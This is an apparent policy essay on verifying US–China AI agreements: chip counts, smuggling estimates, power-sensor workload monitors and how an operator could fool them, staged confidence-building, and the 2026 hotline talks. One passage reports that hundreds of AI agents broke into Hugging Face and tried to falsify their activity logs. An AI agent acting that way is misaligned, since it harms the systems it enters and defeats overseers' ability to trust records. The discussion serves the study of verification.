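Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends the plan against critics who compared its chip rules to an Orwellian dystopia. It also calls the deal "trustless", meaning neither side could defect even if it wanted to. At best, this is true only of chips the other side has found.

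### How many chips are in the missing 1.5%

Under Plan A, the United States would be confident that it had accounted for at least 98.5% of China's chips. In the scenario, the world's chips have the computing power of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029. If every country hid 1.5% of its stock, the hidden chips would have the computing power of about 3 million H100s.

The scenario gives a covert project about 500,000 H100-equivalents. If those are the missing 1.5% of China's stock, the whole stock would be about 33 million, a sixth of the world's.

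At the speed assumed above, the covert project's half a million chips would reach MIRI's upper limit of 10^24 operations in about 67 minutes. But in the scenario, roughly half of the world's 200 million chips go to AI research, so the open projects have about two hundred times as much computing power as the covert one. The Project's claim that a cheat would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage depends largely on this difference.

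The claim also depends on what the covert team can learn from others. Plan A makes AI research public, so the team could read about every new method. The plan is therefore designed to get most of its progress from additional chips, which a covert team can't copy, and to slow improvements in algorithms. Under MIRI's treaty, honest developers would stop advancing, and a covert team with the same 500,000 chips could overtake them much sooner. A treaty that halts large training runs may therefore need a more complete count of chips than one that lets them continue.

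Evidence from smuggling suggests that finding 98.5% of chips is an ambitious goal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total. That implies a total of around 2 million, of which investigators could miss only 1.5%, or 30,000. Even if they had found every other chip in China, they could have missed no more than about 5% of the smuggled ones. Epoch AI's 90% confidence range for the number smuggled, 290,000 to 1.6 million, is more than 40 times as wide as that 30,000-chip margin.

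The estimate for 2029 could still be right. Epoch AI worked from indictments and press reports, while a Chinese government that had signed a deal could order owners to declare their chips and let inspectors look for the rest. The old chips will also matter less as the stock grows. If all 660,000 were still working and hidden in 2029, they would be 2% of 33 million. But that alone exceeds the 1.5% allowance, and smuggling probably didn't stop in 2025. Finding 98.5% would require China's help in tracing chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, so verification would depend on goodwill even though it is described as "trustless".

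### Why it is easier to check that machines are off

An inspector can confirm that a chip stays off by unplugging it, sealing the cable and checking the seal later. If a chip is running, the inspector has to work out what it is doing, because permitted and forbidden work both draw power. Negotiators who have only crude checks will therefore be tempted to ban more than they need to.

David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, argues that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres, and that better tools would allow them to restart. He says he is not an expert, but a co-author of Plan A has made a similar argument. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, claims that nearly every form of pacing milder than switching off the chips requires verified accounts of how companies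 use their compute. This includes rules that do not mention compute. For example, a company told to wait nine months before using a new model in its own research could break the rule by running the model on unmonitored chips.

The Institute for Progress had this problem in mind when it warned that pacing could turn into pausing. Fist and colleagues want the government to specify in advance when automated AI research would pose severe risks. Once research reached that point, the government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They say this will be "impossible to implement" without preparation now. They also fear that a political backlash would lead to blunter measures, such as broad bans on new data centres.

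Adding c, the value of the AI services that a state gives up, to the signing formula shows how much the bluntness matters. With B = 10, L = 100, q = 0.3 and s = 1 as before, a shutdown that lets inspectors catch 95% of cheating but gives up AI services worth 12 would be worth −4.5 to the state. A treaty with better instruments that catches only 80% but gives up services worth 1 would be worth +2. If a frightening accident raised B to 20, the shutdown would be worth +5.5. Governments may therefore accept a crude treaty only when they are very frightened, but could accept one with better tools when they are merely worried.

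### Slowing down without switching off

MIRI's drafters intend their treaty to pause AI development. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is far more risk than any industry is allowed to take. They add that waiting for better tools could make monitoring harder, because chips will spread to more places and supply chains may become less concentrated. A government that thinks the danger is a thousand times smaller will not be convinced by the first argument but might still accept the second.

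In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who helped write Plan A, try to design a slowdown that leaves the machines on. Each AI company would keep a database of all its work, recording how many chip-hours each job took, who ran it, and which model and data it used. Companies would then publish summaries. In their example, capabilities research falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers.

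Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method could not reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong reason to falsify the records. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that declared 20% for capabilities research could really be using 26%, which is nearly a third more than it admitted but still far less than before the slowdown. The 6% figure is their estimate for a proposed system meant to audit companies rather than hostile states.

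Simple sensors might also do more than the drafters of crude treaties expect. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026), a coil around a power cable recorded the current to an AI chip for 23.4 hours while the chip was idle, training or running models. Software learned the patterns of the permitted work, idling and inference, and flagged anything different, so it needed no examples of cheating. It flagged at least 99.9% of the periods of forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. When training alternated with declared inference, it caught all 188 hidden episodes with a median delay of three seconds, which would be quick enough even for the six-hour run in the table.

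The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of honest work. If 100,000 chips each had a monitor with the same error rate, inspectors would get about 11,000 false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to give a reliable rate, and engineers could probably reduce it by requiring several warnings before alerting anyone. But 23.4 hours of recordings are weak evidence of how the monitor would perform across a whole data centre.

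A subtler weakness is that the operator supplies the recording of permitted work. If the recording omits some of that work, the constant alarms make the omission obvious. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor may learn to ignore training and raise no alarm. An inspector could prevent this by choosing the jobs and watching them run. A few days of intrusive access might then make months of remote monitoring more trustworthy, although the operator would need a new recording whenever its permitted work changed.

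Governments could also begin with a less demanding rule. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare any training run above a certain size before it started and let the other side monitor it. Developers could keep training while engineers improved the checks, and each side would have warning of the other's progress. The agreement would appeal to both only if neither expected a temporary lead to bring a lasting advantage, because a country that did would want to hide its progress.

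### Would the parties accept better tools later?

A crude treaty that kept chips idle would at least create customers for verification tools, because the chips' owners would be very keen to pay for any device that let them switch the chips back on. At 2025 prices, 200 million H100s would cost more than $6 trillion. The same computing power will be much cheaper by 2029. If it costs a tenth as much, or about $625 billion, and chips last five years, leaving them all idle for a year would waste about $125 billion. That is more than 600 times the cost of the $200 million research programme in the funding example.

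The two governments, however, might disagree about how urgently they need such devices. A country with more chips loses more while they are idle, so Washington would probably press for new devices, and Beijing could demand concessions before approving them.

Beijing would also want to know what else the devices could do. It already suspects American chips of containing backdoors. Plan A would eventually put the two countries in a state of "mutually assured compute destruction", which implies that each could destroy the other's computing power. The other side's engineers would thoroughly inspect any equipment that helped to do this.

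A new device could also pass every technical test and still leave one government unsatisfied. War on the Rocks points out that in the 1963 dispute over the number of nuclear inspections, each side's figure came from a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept, not from the seismologists.

Scher and colleagues give the decision to a small Executive Council, so fewer states must agree to a change. But with two members, either could still block a new device. Negotiators could avoid some of these arguments by writing the handover rules into the treaty, including a joint test, the pass mark, and which machines may restart once a device passes. Without such rules, a disagreement about measurement can last for years, as it did with the Threshold Test Ban.

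The later the tools arrive, the more likely the treaty is to collapse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that while most machines are off there is a 20% chance each year that a government leaves and the treaty collapses. The chance of collapse is then 36% over two years and 67% over five. If factories keep producing chips during the pause, a government that leaves after five years will also have many more chips with which to start training immediately. Limiting chip production would reduce this danger, at a further cost to the industry.

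Governments could ease the pressure by restarting some machines before others. Sites that serve only text could restart first, using the slow connections that Scher and Thiergart describe. Sites that need fast outside connections would have to wait for better instruments.

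## Trust-building stages between the United States and China

A treaty that relies on inspectors from its first day requires both governments to be willing to let them in, and the United States and China are not close to that. They could start with contacts that require much less, such as a hotline for AI accidents, then move on to joint tests and visits, and finally to a narrow binding rule. In September 2026 they agreed to set up the hotline.

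### How the stages would work

Each stage should tell both sides enough to decide whether the next one is worth the risk.

| Stage | What each side learns | What it risks | What would justify moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A channel for reporting incidents | Who answers, how fast, and whether the reports are true | Revealing weaknesses in its own models or networks | Prompt, accurate reports of real incidents or drills |
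| Shared definitions | Which activities worry the other side | Accepting a term that later counts against it | Officials in both countries classify the same test cases alike |
| Joint technical tests at a mock or neutral site | How often the instruments catch staged cheating | Showing the other side how to defeat them | The tools reach a pass mark set in advance |
| Reciprocal visits to real data centres | Whether a declaration matches the building | Exposing locations, capacity and commercial secrets | Hosts grant access on time and can explain discrepancies |
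| A narrow binding rule | Whether the other side keeps a promise that costs it something | Holding back while the other side cheats | A record of compliance good enough to support a wider rule |

The stages could make each side less afraid of being cheated, but only if a country that meant to cheat would have trouble passing them. Suppose the United States initially thinks there is a 50% chance that China would cheat on an AI agreement. Suppose also that China would pass a given stage 90% of the time if it meant to comply, and 60% of the time if it meant to cheat. (These numbers are invented.) After China passed three stages, the American estimate should fall to about 23%. In the signing formula, with B = 10, L = 100 and s = 2, tools that catch 65% of cheating would then be enough, compared with 84% at the start.

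A state that plans to cheat can attend meetings and sign statements almost as easily as an honest one. Suppose an honest state passes each such stage 95% of the time and a cheating state passes 90% of the time. Three successes would then lower the estimated chance that a state plans to cheat only from 50% to 46%, and the verification tools would still have to catch 83% of cheating.

The stages can also help without increasing trust, by producing tested instruments and people who know how to run an inspection. This matters because there is little trust to build on. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, has led an unofficial AI dialogue with Tsinghua University for seven years. In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), Edelman describes the dialogue's context as "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest".

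Joint technical tests would probably contribute most to verification. The two governments could buy a small cluster, put it in a country they both accept, and load it with a model whose weights are already public, so that neither exposes anything of its own. One team would run permitted jobs mixed with some forbidden ones while the other tried to find the forbidden ones, and then they would swap roles. If a method caught all 30 of 30 staged violations, the two sides could be 95% confident that it catches at least about 90% of violations of that kind. For the same confidence that it catches at least 99%, it would have to catch about 300 in a row.

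Like the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, tests in which teams try to cheat the verification instruments could settle an argument about the instruments when negotiators could not settle it by talking. But the tests would cover only the kinds of cheating the teams had thought of, and a team that found a way to beat the instruments might keep it secret.

The two countries may not have time to finish each stage before starting the next. If each of the first four stages took a year, a binding rule could not begin before late 2030. But the Institute for Progress cites statements by the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic suggesting that AI research could be fully automated by 2028. Engineers could begin joint tests while diplomats were still arguing about definitions, though visits to working data centres would probably have to wait until the tests had gone well.

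### What the two governments agreed in 2026

The United States and China had held no official talks on AI for two years when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. After the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

In September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, American officials proposed a way for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents. Days later, Trump and Xi met in Washington, and both governments published what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are nearly identical, although the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, where the Chinese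 one refers to AI. The governments would hold a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

Before the November summit, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the dialogue.

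The reported results of the Shenzhen meeting differ in how firm they are:

- *Greater cooperation on AI.* Beijing included this in its official account, along with a plan to develop a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough.
- *Human involvement in military decisions.* Bessent described this agreement in a television interview. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that it was not in any written statement released after the talks.
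- *"Joint guardrails".* Trump announced these to reporters on 20 November. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what they would be, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Even Bessent's account of the military agreement leaves its scope uncertain. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first phrase would cover a drone choosing its route, but the second might not. The same article cites a report by the Chinese news agency Xinhua that Xi told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", which is a proposal, not an announcement of a deal.

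Trump's guardrails are also hard to reconcile with his speech in Shenzhen the day before, in which he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. He may see a deal between two leaders as different from global regulation. Nobody has written the guardrails down yet, so compliance with them can't be verified.

The year's firm results are therefore agreements to talk and to create an incident channel. Neither the two September texts nor the aims Bessent gave for November mention ways to check compliance. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms. It classes them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less secretive and help them communicate. According to TechRadar's *Trump and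 Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the military agreement.

### What the incident channel still needs

Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

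Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents at home. They would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. He thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two governments to focus on incidents that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

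These thresholds could lead to different decisions about the same incident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. If the victim had been a similar Chinese company, Triolo's trigger would have required a call to Beijing, but Chan's might not have unless the break-in did serious damage.

A government that had ordered an attack would also use the channel to say it was an accident, so the other side would want records it could check. The agents that broke into Hugging Face tried to falsify the logs of what they had done, so the company's own records might not be enough. A network tap that recorded traffic where the agents couldn't alter it would provide better evidence. To investigate accidents, both governments might therefore want some of the equipment they would later need to verify a treaty. They would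 still have to agree on how much of the recording to share.

The channel could still be useful in a crisis. Triolo thinks it could survive periods of tension, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. If a company worries that reporting a flaw to Washington will reveal it to Beijing, it will report as little as the law allows.

### Recommendations 22 and 23

In Recommendation 22 of its plan, the Institute for Progress proposes using the new dialogue to prepare for verification. American and Chinese officials would discuss developing and aligning guidelines for managing the risks of automated AI research. They would also discuss which verification technologies to use and in what setting, for example whether to audit each other or rely on a third party.

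The Institute cites the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which American and Chinese companies signed at a summit in Seoul in 2024, as a precedent for joint guidelines. The commitments were voluntary, so they are a better precedent for agreeing on guidelines than for checking whether anyone follows them.

The United States and China could benefit from discussing verification technologies even if no treaty is in sight. The Institute expects each country to develop its own tools, and before engineers start building, a few meetings could show them which designs the other side would reject. Officials would not have to promise to use any of the tools, so the talks would be easier to start but also easier to abandon.

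The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science is a group of countries that each have a national AI institute. In Recommendation 23, the Institute for Progress proposes that the network's members work with countries outside it that have similar institutes, including China, on risk guidelines and verification techniques. Once these countries have agreed on good practices, they could persuade more governments to adopt them.

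The Institute gives two reasons for involving other countries. Their developers will eventually be able to build increasingly advanced AI systems. American and Chinese companies also use a lot of computing power in third countries, which a verification system could not ignore. If Chinese engineers train a model on American chips in Thailand, inspectors need Thai permission to visit the site. A third country could also host the joint tests, and its engineers might act as referees if both sides considered it neutral.

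### What experts outside government have proposed

Unofficial talks have gone further on definitions than official ones. In November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants met in Dubai to work on a framework for ranking AI risks, according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS). They worked through specific scenarios and compared what each side meant by "loss of control".

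Two participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue published more specific proposals shortly before the September summit. According to The Straits Times article *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposed that only humans be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University would also bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons, and would protect critical systems in energy, finance and healthcare. He wants a military hotline because automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene.

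Jiang also asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same words to justify different levels of autonomy. For example, if an officer has ten seconds to approve a list of targets drawn up by an AI system, one country might call that human control and the other might not. Officials from both countries could each classify twenty such cases in private and then compare their answers, which would reveal disagreements that a joint statement would hide.

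Checking the rules themselves would be much harder. To confirm that a person decides on every serious cyberattack, an inspector would have to examine military software and procedures, which both countries would be extremely reluctant to show. The scheme relies mainly on each side's interest in avoiding an accidental war. That may be enough for a hotline, but it would not reassure a government that suspected the other of automating its forces in secret.

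The first binding rule could cover AI in the nuclear domain or AI training at civilian data centres. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that agreements about AI in the nuclear domain may have more potential than agreements about AI or nuclear weapons separately. This is politically plausible, since Presidents Xi and Biden endorsed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024. But a nuclear rule that nobody could check would give engineers and inspectors almost no practice at verification. A requirement to announce large training runs at listed civilian data centres would be harder to negotiate, but it would test the declarations, instruments and visits that a broader AI treaty needs.

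Joint work would also need funding. In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for global funds to support independent research on AI safety and verification. A shared fund could pay engineers in both countries to work on the same design, which would give China a say in it from the start.

### Chinese positions and expertise

Beijing publicly favours cooperation. After the May summit, Guo said the two countries needed to work together to "promote the development and improve the governance of AI". In July, Xi told a conference in Shanghai that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He was talking largely about access to the technology, and did not say China would accept limits on its own developers.

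The clearest academic statement is *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), in which Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition. An editor's note to the Chinese version, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), lists the aims of a dialogue as managing shared risks, building "technical confidence" (技术信心) and preventing competition from causing a crisis. Technical confidence could include verification, but the note does not define the term.

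Chinese doubts about American motives extend beyond chips. In Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), the economist Cui Fan says the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. The same article calls nuclear negotiations among China, the United States and Russia "neither fair nor realistic" at this stage because China's arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries'.

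Beijing could easily apply this argument to AI. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States has about ten times as much AI computing power as China. A rule freezing both countries at their present levels would be easy to describe and perhaps easier to verify than most, but China would see it as locking in the gap. Joint tests cannot resolve that dispute, which Friedman considers more basic than verification. An incident channel or a requirement to announce training runs would avoid the dispute for a while, because neither limits how much computing power a country may have.

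China has its own reasons to want information about American AI. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told ThePrint that the Chinese side had expressed concern about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models enough. American planners usually ask how Washington could check on Beijing, but a Chinese official reading about hundreds of escaped OpenAI agents might reasonably care more about how Beijing could check on Washington.

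The two countries are unevenly prepared for joint technical work. The Berkeley workshop found that China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. Researchers at Tsinghua and Fudan could help with the incident channel and shared definitions, but their published work concerns risk categories, crises and diplomacy. Joint tests would also need engineers who know how to tap a cable or attack a sealed server. China certainly has such engineers, but they may not have been asked to work on this problem.

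Earlier talks had a similar mismatch. The United States sent technical experts to the Geneva meeting in May 2024, while China sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because China seemed to treat the dialogue as part of a wider effort to stabilise relations, while Washington treated it as a specialised way to manage technological risks.

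By September 2026 the American side had moved towards diplomacy. Bessent, who deals with China mainly on economic matters, led the talks, which took place during trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). This arrangement gets senior officials' attention for AI, but it also exposes the dialogue to trade disputes, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. A separate technical group could keep meeting if the ministers stopped.

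### Whether modest contact can lead to more

Several analysts doubt that the United States and China can agree on much more than their leaders did in September. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's limited results might be close to the most the two countries could manage. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. Chan thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

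The two governments' statements about competition support them. Bessent presented the military agreement as compatible with pursuing technological advantage, and Trump said after the summit that whoever wins in AI wins. A leader who believes that will see a hotline as a way to make the race safer without slowing it down.

McGuire and Chan are mainly judging the chance of a major agreement, but the early stages can be worthwhile without one. McGuire thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and serve as a confidence-building measure. Sisson does not expect breakthroughs either, but told VOA that even a modest agreement could lay a foundation for later cooperation. The seismologists' work while the test-ban talks were suspended is an encouraging precedent.

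The comparison with the seismologists is favourable only if the contact produces something that lasts. They had a permanent group and a technical task, whereas the AI dialogue so far has a promise to exchange views, and staff who only relay messages will not learn how to inspect a data centre. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that endorsement by the leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow through.

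Modest contact between the two governments would build verification capacity more reliably if it included practical exercises. Officials could start with a drill in which one side reports an invented incident and the other has a day to ask for evidence. The drill would show who responds, which records a company can produce, and how long it takes to decide whether the records are genuine, without revealing real secrets. Technical staff from both countries could then run the same scenario on a test cluster. The governments could do this without wanting a treaty, but each would have to let its engineers work with the other's.

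Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A written definition of an incident and a list of people responsible for the channel would be small results, but they would help verification more than another statement about human control.
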